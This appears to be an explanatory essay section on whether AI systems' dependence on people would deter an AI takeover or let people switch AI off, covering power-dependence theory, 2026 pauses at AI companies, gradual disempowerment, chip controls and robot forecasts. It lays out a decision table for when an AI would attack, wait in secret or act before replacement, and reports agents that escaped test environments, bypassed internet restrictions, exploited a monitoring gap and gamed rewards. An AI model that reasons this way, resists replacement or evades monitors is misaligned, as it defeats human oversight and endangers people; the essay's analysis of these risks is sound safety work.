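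An AI that needs people might not need to win over a majority of them. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper about ways AI could lead to everyone's death, two AI systems announce that they are the new government. More than a few per cent of people accept this, but fewer than half, and a world war follows between those who accept and those who refuse. The supporters include employees of the company that made the systems' robots, who know what the machines can do. The story is fictional and isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it is consistent with what the survival version assumes, since the AI systems need people and keep those who will work with them.

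RAND has also studied a crisis that stops short of extinction. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) reports on exercises about a robot insurgency. Participants prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that is harder to disrupt, and a detailed plan made before the crisis began. Such exercises can show what people think they lack, but not how likely the crisis is.

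### Waiting until people are no longer necessary

An AI that needs people today might not need them later, and it can take this into account if it plans ahead. In discussion with readers of *The AI apocalypse myth*, even its author came to accept that AI systems will eventually stop needing humans. He compared them to a child who becomes independent of its parents, and said that murdering the parents would be a strange next step. He thought such systems might leave to explore the universe instead. He may be right, but this is a claim about AI's goodwill, since its dependence on people would no longer protect them.

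Readers of the same post offered two comparisons. The first was Uber, which needed human drivers to make money but still spent heavily on research into driverless cars. It gave up its own project in 2020 but now sells rides in other companies' driverless taxis. The second, grimmer comparison was to horses. Americans kept more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s, when farms and cities depended on them. Cars and tractors then took over the work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left, a decline that required no hostility toward the animals.

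*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains why an AI that depends on people might try to end that dependence rather than wait. People who maintain an AI can also switch it off. If the AI wants above all to keep running, its surest course is to stop needing people and then prevent them from interfering. Until then, the same goal gives it a reason to protect the people it needs.

Efficiency is another reason to replace people. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and the risk of extinction, any essential tasks that people still perform become bottlenecks once machines have taken over the others. An AI that wanted the economy to grow as fast as possible would want to automate these tasks too. In the omnicide story, the ruling AI systems do so for commercial reasons, privately building a fleet of robots that can run the economy without people.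 The surviving humans don't notice because they no longer have the power to investigate, and the AI systems then use the humans as raw material.

*The Economics of p(doom)* also offers a simple way to calculate how long humanity might last after a takeover. Let *m* be the extinction hazard, which is the rate at which extinction strikes if it has not happened yet. If *m* stays constant, the chance that humanity is still alive after *t* years is:

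M(*t*) = e^(−*mt*)

Humanity's expected lifespan is then 1/*m*. With a hazard of 5 per cent a year, it is 20 years.

Now suppose that the AI needs people for the first 20 years, and that the hazard is only 0.1 per cent a year during that time and 5 per cent a year afterwards. These numbers are only illustrative. Humanity has a 98 per cent chance of surviving the first 20 years, but only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 40. The period of dependence raises humanity's expected lifespan from 20 years to about 39, but doesn't reduce the danger that follows. People could use the extra time to regain control, if the AI had left them any way of doing so.

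### When would an AI prefer to wait?

Waiting has its own risk, since people might discover the AI's plans and stop it. A simple comparison shows how this affects its choice. Leave aside whether the AI could kill everyone, and suppose that it cares only about reaching some long-term goal. It has three options:

- It can attack at once. It then reaches its goal with probability *s*, the chance that it can keep itself running with untested skills.
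- It can prepare in secret and attack later. If *d* is the chance that people find out and stop it, and the preparation is sure to work otherwise, it reaches its goal with probability 1 − *d*.
- It can go on working with people, which gives it a probability *v* of reaching its goal.

The table uses made-up numbers to compare these options in three situations.

| Situation | Attack now (*s*) | Prepare first (1 − *d*) | Work with people (*v*) |
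|---|---|---|---|
| People would share little of its goal | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| People would help with most of its goal | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| People are about to replace it | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

An immediate attack ranks last in the first two situations because *s* is low, as the AI Impacts post argues. A low *s* does not determine which of the other two options ranks first. Richards and colleagues in effect expect *v* to be high, while people who fear a patient AI expect *d* to be low and *v* to be less than 1 − *d*.

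In the last row, by contrast, the AI has almost nothing to lose, because the company that runs it plans to replace it next week with a system that has other goals. A 10 per cent chance of surviving alone is then better than the alternatives. Dependence therefore deters an AI least when people are about to get rid of it. Even then, the AI would need a way to kill everyone at short notice, and RAND's findings suggest that this would be extremely hard.

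### Systems that the risk would not deter

All of this assumes an AI that plans well for its own survival. An AI that was reckless, mistaken or indifferent to its future might destroy the people it needed.

Recklessness is the best documented of these failings. In the 2026 incidents, agents took increasingly extreme steps to pass tests, with little apparent regard for the consequences. An agent focused only on its current task will not hold back because technicians may be unavailable in five years. But according to RAND, causing extinction would take years of concealed, coordinated effort, and a system capable of that would usually also foresee that it needs electricity. Reckless AI is therefore unlikely to cause extinction, though it is likely to cause smaller disasters.

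An AI could also plan carefully and still be wrong about whether it could manage without people. It might successfully simulate a chip factory, then discover too late that the real machines needed adjustments nobody had written down. People make such mistakes even when their livelihoods are at stake. In the 1980s, Canadian government scientists overestimated the number of cod off Newfoundland, and boats kept catching too many. The government closed the fishery in 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their work. An AI that had never run a factory seems quite likely to make this kind of mistake. For extinction to follow, it would also have to be hostile and able to kill everybody. The AI would eventually fail too, but only after people had died.

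Some AI systems might not care whether they survive. The AI Impacts post acknowledges that a transformative AI may have no long-term goals, in which case the post's argument does not apply. It adds that such an AI would also have less reason to gather power or kill everyone. This is a fair reply, but it overlooks AI systems with a goal that they can complete once and for all. A guided missile pursues its target effectively even though hitting the target destroys the missile. An AI with a destructive goal of that kind would value its own survival only until it had achieved the goal.

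An AI that needs people would probably want them all dead only if somebody gave it that goal or its training went wrong in an unusual way. Some people commit murder-suicide, and a person who wanted everyone dead could give an AI the same aim. Nobody has good evidence about how often training would produce this goal by chance. Today's models do not show consistent long-term goals of any kind, so indifference to their own survival seems common and a settled wish for human extinction seems rare.

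*The AI apocalypse myth* predicts that other AI systems would restrain a suicidal one, since most would prefer to go on existing. Many systems might well do this if they noticed the danger in time and could act together. But the cod fishery had thousands of participants who all needed the fish, and each boat still gained by catching more. As one reader pointed out in reply, the other systems would also have less reason to step in once they could all manage without people.

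### Accidents

An AI's interest in keeping its technicians alive does not prevent accidents, because an accident involves no decision to destroy anyone. Richards and colleagues think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, but they accept that AI could accidentally help to cause millions of deaths. Their example is an AI system that behaves unexpectedly while it controls nuclear weapons. They think a flawed and not very intelligent system is more likely to cause such a disaster than a superintelligent one.

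RAND's conclusion that extinction would not happen by accident is therefore somewhat reassuring about extinction, but not about disasters that leave survivors. The reassurance comes from how many people there are and how widely they are spread, so it would be much the same if AI did not depend on people.

The survival version of the objection is strongest against Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone dies in the same second, if AI still needs human skills at that point. One critic of *The AI apocalypse myth* granted that it made a valid argument against complete extinction in the short to medium term. An AI that plans well, if it caused extinction, would probably take control first, build what it needed to run without people, and only then kill them. Needing people would give it no reason to avoid taking control. To prevent the later stages, people would have to stop it while it still relied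 on their work.

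## Does dependence let people switch AI off?

The shutdown version of the niche objection is that people can always stop an AI because they supply what it needs. Cutting the supply would stop the AI, but somebody has to decide to do it, and that decision depends on what people know, who is in charge and how much they would lose by shutting it off.

### Power and dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, offers a simple theory of how dependence creates power. Emerson, a sociologist, treats power as a feature of a relationship and not of a person, so it makes no sense to call somebody powerful without saying over whom. His central equation is:

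Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B depends more on A the more B wants what A controls, and less as B finds other ways to get it. If those other ways are expensive, B stays more dependent. Emerson leaves the exact formula to later research.

Emerson illustrates the idea with two children who have no other playmates and so depend on each other equally. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends only one of them. Because that child now has an alternative, Emerson predicts that he will slowly come to dominate his old friend, although neither has become stronger or cleverer.

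The equation applies in both directions. People's power over an AI equals the AI's dependence on them, which is high if the AI can run only in one company's data centre and lower if other owners would also run it. The AI's power over people equals their dependence on it, which grows as they want its services more and lose other ways of getting the same work done.

Emerson calls the difference between the two parties' power a power advantage. Suppose, on a made-up scale from 0 to 10, that an AI's dependence on people is 9 and people's dependence on the AI is 2, which gives people an advantage of 7. If people's dependence then rises to 8, their advantage falls to 1, even though the AI still depends on them as much as before. The shutdown version leaves out this change because it accounts only for the AI's dependence.

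Emerson wrote about people and groups, which have goals and respond to threats. Threatening to switch off an AI that doesn't care whether it runs would not change its behaviour, although cutting the power would still stop it. His account fits people's dependence on AI better, because people care about their hospitals and bank accounts. An AI doesn't have to threaten anyone to benefit from this dependence. People may leave a faulty system running because they can't manage without it.

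### What it takes to use the switch

To stop an AI by withdrawing what it needs, people have to meet four conditions:

- They notice the problem in time.
- They know which machines to stop.
- They have the authority to stop them, and the will to do so.
- They can bear the cost.

A shutdown can fail because just one condition isn't met. If each condition had a 90 per cent chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all four would be about 66 per cent. If the chance of noticing in time were only 10 per cent, the overall chance would drop to about 7 per cent. In practice, the conditions aren't independent, since an obvious disaster makes people both notice and want to act, but by then some of the damage has happened.

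How easily people can meet the conditions depends on where the AI runs and who uses it.

| Condition | One company's data centre | A service that hospitals and banks rely on | An openly published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing in time | Possible with good monitoring | Harder, because each customer sees only part of the problem | Nobody sees what all the copies are doing |
| Knowing which machines to stop | Usually easy | Harder, because the service may run at several sites and inside other products | Nobody has a list of the copies |
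| Authority and will | The company's managers can decide | The provider can decide, but customers may object | Each owner decides separately |
| Bearing the cost | Delayed research and lost income | Postponed treatment and payments | Usually small for each owner |

### One company's data centre

A company that runs an experimental model on its own computers can stop it without anyone's permission and with little harm to outsiders. The main difficulty is noticing that something is wrong. US Rep. Casar's office wrote in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest of its 2026 break-ins went undetected for roughly three months, until a review that began on 23 July. Before then, Anthropic had generally run automated checks on only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests had run.

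Both companies have since strengthened their monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more sophisticated automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

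AI monitoring makes a shutdown more practical, but it also leaves people relying on AI to alert them when AI needs to be stopped. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Humans could not read the activity records fast enough by themselves. If the monitoring systems have the same blind spots as the systems they monitor, people might never receive an alert.

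### A service that hospitals and banks rely on

The biggest obstacle to stopping a widely used service is often the disruption it would cause. A hospital where 20 specialists read scans might bring in an AI system and keep only 5 of them. If the AI then stopped for two weeks, the remaining specialists could do a quarter of the work at their old speed, leaving a backlog of 10.5 days of scans. If the hospital had kept 15 specialists, the backlog would be 3.5 days. The AI is equally good in both cases, but managers would be far more reluctant to switch it off with only 5 specialists left.

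A provider could also take steps short of stopping the whole service, such as returning to an older model, removing the system's internet access, or requiring a person to approve each action. These measures cost much less than a full shutdown, so a sensible provider would be more willing to use them. They work only if the fault lies in the new model or in the permissions the provider has removed. An older model may have the same fault, and some customers may depend on abilities it lacks.

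Even a provider willing to stop may not know what depends on its service. A bank might buy fraud-detection software from a firm that uses a model from a second firm, which runs on computers owned by a third. Switching off the model could block card payments in shops whose owners have never heard of it. Unless somebody had mapped these connections beforehand, the provider would have to discover them during an emergency.

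### Openly published models

When a company publishes a model openly, anyone can download and run it. The company can't take those copies back, and their owners can ignore any safer version it releases. Every copy still needs electricity and working chips, and any owner can unplug their own computer. But stopping the model everywhere would require all the owners to act. If 10,000 people each ran a copy and 99 per cent of them agreed to stop, 100 copies would keep running.

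A government could order websites to remove a published model's file and cloud companies to stop running it. This would make the model harder to obtain, and the remaining copies might be able to do much less work, since large data centres have most of the computing power. But the order would not reach a private server in another country. Researchers have also studied whether AI systems can copy themselves onto other machines. A system that could do this undetected would create some of the same problems even if its developer had never published it.

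Open publication also has a benefit, which Emerson's theory helps explain. A hospital with its own copy of a model depends less on any one supplier, so no supplier can cut it off or dictate terms. Hugging Face benefited in this way when it used an openly available model to investigate the July attack. Having their own copies protects users from a company's control, but it also prevents the company from recalling the model.

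### The pauses of July to September 2026

The best evidence about whether companies will use the switch comes from three pauses that followed the 2026 incidents.

| Company and period | What prompted it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be dangerous in cybersecurity | Some use of advanced models in research, then training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks for that training, longer for the largest planned run |
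| Anthropic, July and August | Break-ins and other unauthorised actions during security tests | Security tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | An agent that reached an outside chatbot | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, by OpenAI's count |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped advanced models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on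 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued. Experts told the magazine that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI cited "great cost" and delays to its research but gave no figure.

Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. By the end of August, both kinds of testing and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk training environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a smaller intervention in February, when the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training and restarted from an earlier copy because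 it had seen signs that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Researchers can do this because they keep earlier copies of a model in training, but restoring one doesn't undo anything the model has already done to other people's computers.

### How the September pause ended

OpenAI stopped an agent's training run after the agent contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, and later extended the pause to all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether it should have. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule from August applied to this alert, staff took about five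 times as long as it allowed.

The delay matters because nearly every other condition for a shutdown was met. The monitoring had worked, the company knew which run was responsible, and its staff had the authority to end the run and little to lose by doing so. They still hesitated because they expected a machine to act and weren't sure what its inaction meant.

Before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting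 them.

The company's figure of 11 days appears to count from the incident on 20 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* dates the decision to halt development to Friday 25 September or just after, which would make the wider pause about six days long. OpenAI does not plan to resume training the model involved, and it expects to pause again as AI develops and other problems emerge.

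In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

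### What the pauses leave untested

The pauses show that AI companies will sometimes stop work for safety reasons, contrary to the most pessimistic view. Two leading developers each halted some of their most valuable research for weeks. But they chose what to stop and when to restart, and both had commercial reasons to keep the interruption short. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if its models' abilities outran its control over them, and withdrew that commitment in February. Anthropic still paused some work in the summer, which suggests that an embarrassing incident can do more than a written promise to make a company pause.

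All three pauses mainly affected research and testing. Neither company had to withdraw a service from hospitals or banks, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether anyone would accept that disruption.

The agents also do not seem to have been trying to avoid a shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Redwood had found they were seeking high scores rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. An AI that did want to keep running would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as its models later showed, even though nothing suggests that the models were deliberately hiding it. Problems would probably be harder to notice in a system that was deliberately hiding them.

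### Growing dependence on AI

Switching AI off tends to become more disruptive as people use it more. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 per cent of the British financial firms that responded already used AI, and about a third of their uses came from outside suppliers. Only 2 per cent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Companies that develop AI use it more heavily, and by May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code.

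These figures measure use, not dependence. A bank that uses AI to summarise documents could go back to having staff read them. A software company might find it harder to return to writing all its code by hand, especially if it had since hired fewer programmers. To measure dependence in Emerson's sense, researchers would have to ask how well an organisation could work a week after losing its AI systems. Few surveys include that question.

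Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that growing reliance on AI could cost people their influence over society without any AI attacking them or even seeking power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
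2. AI will increasingly replace that work and thought, because it will be cheaper or better.
3. Institutions that need people less will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to make them do so.
4. Losses in one area will make losses in others more likely, since companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

Conclusion: people could permanently lose control over their future, and might eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

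The argument about institutions closely resembles Emerson's equation. A government listens to its citizens partly because it needs their labour, taxes and military service. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would threaten that revenue. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and taxes on wages provided only 20 per cent, the same strike would threaten a quarter as much. Citizens could still vote, but one of their main ways of defending the vote would be weaker.

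Human skills could start to decline before AI can do the work well. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in skills that machines may soon replace. If students think AI will read medical scans, for example, fewer of them will train to do it. Hospitals would then lose their alternative to AI some years before AI was good enough to rely on.

Competition makes this hard to resist. A company that checks every decision by hand may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may worry about falling behind a rival. Each might want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

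They also distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich and perhaps get richer, but control a shrinking share of what the economy does. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and ordinary necessities become unaffordable. The milder outcome could easily look like success because incomes would be rising, so people might see no reason to switch AI off until doing so had become very expensive.

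### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that scenarios of this kind leave out the people who would object. He accepts that Kulveit and colleagues improve on older accounts by including politics, culture and the economy. But he objects that in their scenario each loss of human influence leads to another and nothing counteracts this, although societies have often reflected on new technologies and fought over them.

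Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to a door that inventors open but people still decide whether to go through. Their decision depends on what they believe about the technology as well as on what it does. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its finances were sound. Fear of AI could similarly produce strikes, bans or political conflict before the technology had done what people feared. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for such a break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

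This is a good objection to any claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. The 2026 pauses are a small example of the feedback Jedlička has in mind, because harmful behaviour by AI led companies to slow its development. However, Jedlička shows that people are likely to resist, but not that they would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that disempowerment could happen, and they think competition and the political influence of wealthy companies may defeat resistance.

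Timing may decide which side is right. People resist most effectively while institutions still need their work, as the Dutch railway strikers did. If they wait until AI can replace them, refusing to work will achieve little. A late reaction could also be dangerous even if it succeeded. As in a bank run, a frightened public that suddenly abandoned AI would harm itself badly if hospitals and payment systems had no other way to operate.

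### Controlling AI through its chips

Compute governance, the oversight of AI through the chips and data centres it needs, turns the shutdown version of the objection into a policy. Supporters point out three ways this hardware differs from software: chips are physical objects that officials can count, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily.

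Governments already use some of this leverage. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 29 days. A project of that size needs a building, a power contract and a large order of chips, all of which leave records.

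Such rules mainly help people identify which machines to stop and give them the authority to stop them. Officials could use a register of large data centres to find out whom to call, and a law could let them order a halt even if the company refused. The rules do much less to help anyone notice misbehaviour inside a data centre, because a dangerous training run and a harmless one can use the same amount of electricity. They also don't reduce the harm to a hospital that loses its AI service. To reduce that harm, a government would have to require hospitals and banks to keep trained staff and practise working without AI.

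The policy also works better for training a model than for running it. A single server with eight advanced chips can run many large openly published models, and officials could hardly keep track of every machine of that size. Training also needs less computing power over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then after four years developers could train an equally capable model with about one eighty-first of the computing power, or about 125 chips instead of 10,000. Officials could lower the threshold, but they would then have to watch far more projects, most of them harmless.

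National borders also limit a government's power to switch AI off. It can close a data centre on its own territory, but it needs another government's help to close one abroad. American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling AI chips to China, so even controls on physical goods can be evaded.

Some researchers propose chips that would stop working unless they regularly received a digital permit. Officials could then shut down even machines they could not find, although chips already in use would be unaffected. Whoever issued the permits would also have power over every legitimate user, and an attacker who disrupted the system could shut down everyone's computers, including a hospital's.

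## How long might AI go on needing people?

People can restrain AI by controlling its chips or refusing to work for it, but only while it needs what they supply. The survival version of the niche objection also holds only for that long. No current system could manage without people, but companies are trying to automate much of the work that keeps AI running, and forecasts of when they might finish differ by decades.

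### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made the question more precise by proposing self-sufficient AI as a milestone. This means AI systems plus physical infrastructure, such as chips, power plants, factories and robots, that together could keep making copies of the systems indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence", a term so vague that some people apply it to existing models.

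To reach it, AI systems would have to do four things without human help:

1. Keep the power and the chips running. Robots would have to operate the power stations and look after the buildings that house the computers.
2. Repair what breaks and replace what wears out, including the robots themselves.
3. Mine and manufacture. The systems could at first make more copies by running their software more efficiently on the same chips. After that they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.
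4. Adapt as conditions change. They would need new sources of energy and materials when the old ones ran short, and ways to cope with their own pollution or with a solar storm that damaged the grid. Cotra expects this to require new science.

To outlast people by fifty years, an AI would have to repair and replace its equipment, but it wouldn't have to grow without limit. The survival version of the niche objection could therefore stop applying to an AI some time before it met Cotra's definition.

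Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose an AI could run a power station with robots, but electricity companies still employed people to do it. If everyone died, the AI might struggle to build the robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects deployment to lag behind ability by no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers are eager to automate and face little regulation. A lag that short seems more likely for chip design than for power stations and mines, which governments regulate closely, although she thinks AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain that automated too slowly.

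### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, covers the arguments for and against this forecast. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median forecast is about fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

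Neither forecast comes from a formal model. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes the outlooks behind such disagreements. People who expect slow change point out that rich economies have grown by about 2 per cent a year for more than a century, and that electricity, television and computers never raised the rate. People who expect fast change look further back, to growth of perhaps 0.1 per cent a year in 3000 BC, and see no reason for the rate to stop rising at 2 per cent. Each group can also explain away the other's arguments, because one thinks enthusiasts always overlook obstacles and the other thinks sceptics always assume that obstacles will be decisive. Cotra and Lee make more progress because they argue about particular machines and jobs.

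### Better minds or better bodies?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Most of these robots can't do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing.

Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by their AI. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without any change to their bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because it requires exactly the right force.

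The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has worked on humanoids since the 1990s, makes the detailed case about hands in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He reports that the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles with the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long to light one.

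Companies such as Tesla and Figure plan to train humanoids largely on videos of people working, and Brooks thinks they are collecting the wrong data. Computers learned to handle speech, images and text after engineers spent many years working out how to record, store and transmit them. Nobody has developed similar technology for touch. Brooks quotes a colleague's estimate that robots trained on human demonstrations are accurate to about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels.

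The match experiment shows how badly people do when they suddenly lose a sense they have always used. The woman did eventually light the match, and a machine that never had that sense might learn another way to do it. One reader of the essay suggested that robots could use infrared, ultrasound and other signals. Brooks replied that he did not object to such methods, only to relying on ordinary cameras.

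Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), goes further in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and denies that hardware is the bottleneck. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. These examples favour Cotra's view, because they show that a capable mind can do skilled work with a crude hand. But employers used remote control only where a person could not be present, and a welder with a hook still has the rest of a human body, including a second arm.

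Brooks also sets a stricter standard than self-sufficiency requires. He is answering companies that promise robots able to do every manual job in places built for people. An AI could instead redesign those places to suit its robots. Even Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if somebody gave machines bigger knobs.

Another of Brooks's objections concerns safety. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by about eight, and he advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot because it may fall on them. This danger could slow sales for years, but it wouldn't stop an AI from using such robots if there were no people left to protect. Brooks expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, and he expects that in fifteen years many robots called humanoids will have wheels and simple grippers.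 His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as do the companies he criticises.

### Repair and the slow spread of robots

Lee considers durability as important as dexterity. A human body can work for decades and heal from a cut finger. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two per charge, and need repairs after a few days. If an elbow motor wears out every week, he says, nobody will be able to use the robot profitably.

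Lee's favourite comparison is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. He saw it working well at an American university about six years before the debate and wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still far from common. He can't say exactly why, but he suspects repairs, the human labour the robots still need, and thin profit margins. Driverless taxis are also spreading slowly, even though the technology now works.

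Delivering lunch earns very little, so Starship is weak evidence about robots that could staff a chip factory. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, made roughly this point. But durability affects the economics of any robot. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the same robot broke beyond repair after one week, it would do only about $5,000 worth of work.

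### Thirteen doublings

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. The time needed depends heavily on how fast production grows. If factories make 10,000 robots a year, the round number that Cotra uses, reaching 100 million a year would require a 10,000-fold increase in output, or about 13.3 doublings.

The table assumes that output was 10,000 in 2025.

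| Output doubles every | Time needed | Reaches 100 million a year in about |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.6 years | 2032 |
| 1 year | 13.3 years | 2038 |
| 2 years | 26.6 years | 2052 |

Starting from the 2025 estimate of 16,000 would save only about two thirds of a doubling. The target makes more difference. If 1 million robots a year were enough, output would have to double fewer than seven times, and at one doubling a year it would reach that level in about 2032.

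The six-month rate probably can't last. Denain and Rivière warn that it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. They found that the first part to run out would be the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire current supply of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Suppliers can expand, and new robot factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, but typically two years or more elsewhere.

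Denain and Rivière then imagine that humanoids become extremely useful at the end of 2027 and demand soars. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that human managers and workers run the expansion. Robots could speed it up by helping to build more robots, but only after the first few waves of production.

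AI's self-sufficiency would depend on how long robots last and what they can do, as well as how many are made. If factories made 100 million robots a year and each lasted a week, fewer than 2 million would be working at any time. If each lasted ten years, the number would eventually reach a billion. The robots would also have to do the necessary jobs, including making more robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories producing 10 million humanoids a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people. Until machines take over those jobs, a robot boom will leave AI relying on another large group of human workers.

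### Skills that nobody has written down

Even dexterous robots would need to know what to do. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Much of what the workers know is tacit, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from causing a fault.

Cotra gives two replies. Companies could train AI systems to do this work before any crisis, because automating it would be profitable. Future systems might also learn new jobs quickly, by reading the manuals, doing the work badly at first and improving through trial and error. The second reply helps only if the AI can keep its power on while it learns. In the first, people would still be running the power supply during the training, but whether companies do the training depends on how much they would gain.

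Lee doubts that the gain would be large. He says chip factories have probably automated most of their routine tasks already, and people are there mainly to deal with breakdowns. Replacing them would save their salaries without making the machines run much faster. Collier and Cotra answer that the shortage of trained people limits how many factories a company can open. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already can't supply as many as AI developers want. Lee agrees that more factories would be very profitable, but he wonders whether expertise is the real obstacle, in which case robot hands alone wouldn't solve the problem.

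Chip factories are also only one part of the supply chain. Collier asks about the thousands of upstream products, many made by small firms with little reason to train an AI for their own work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work. She compares physical work to mental work. Programmers first automated narrow mental tasks such as arithmetic and chess, one at a time, and language models then took on essays, conversation and coding at about the same time. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but language models could learn from a vast amount of existing text, and nobody has a similar record of people fixing machines in chemical plants.

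### Machines that grow

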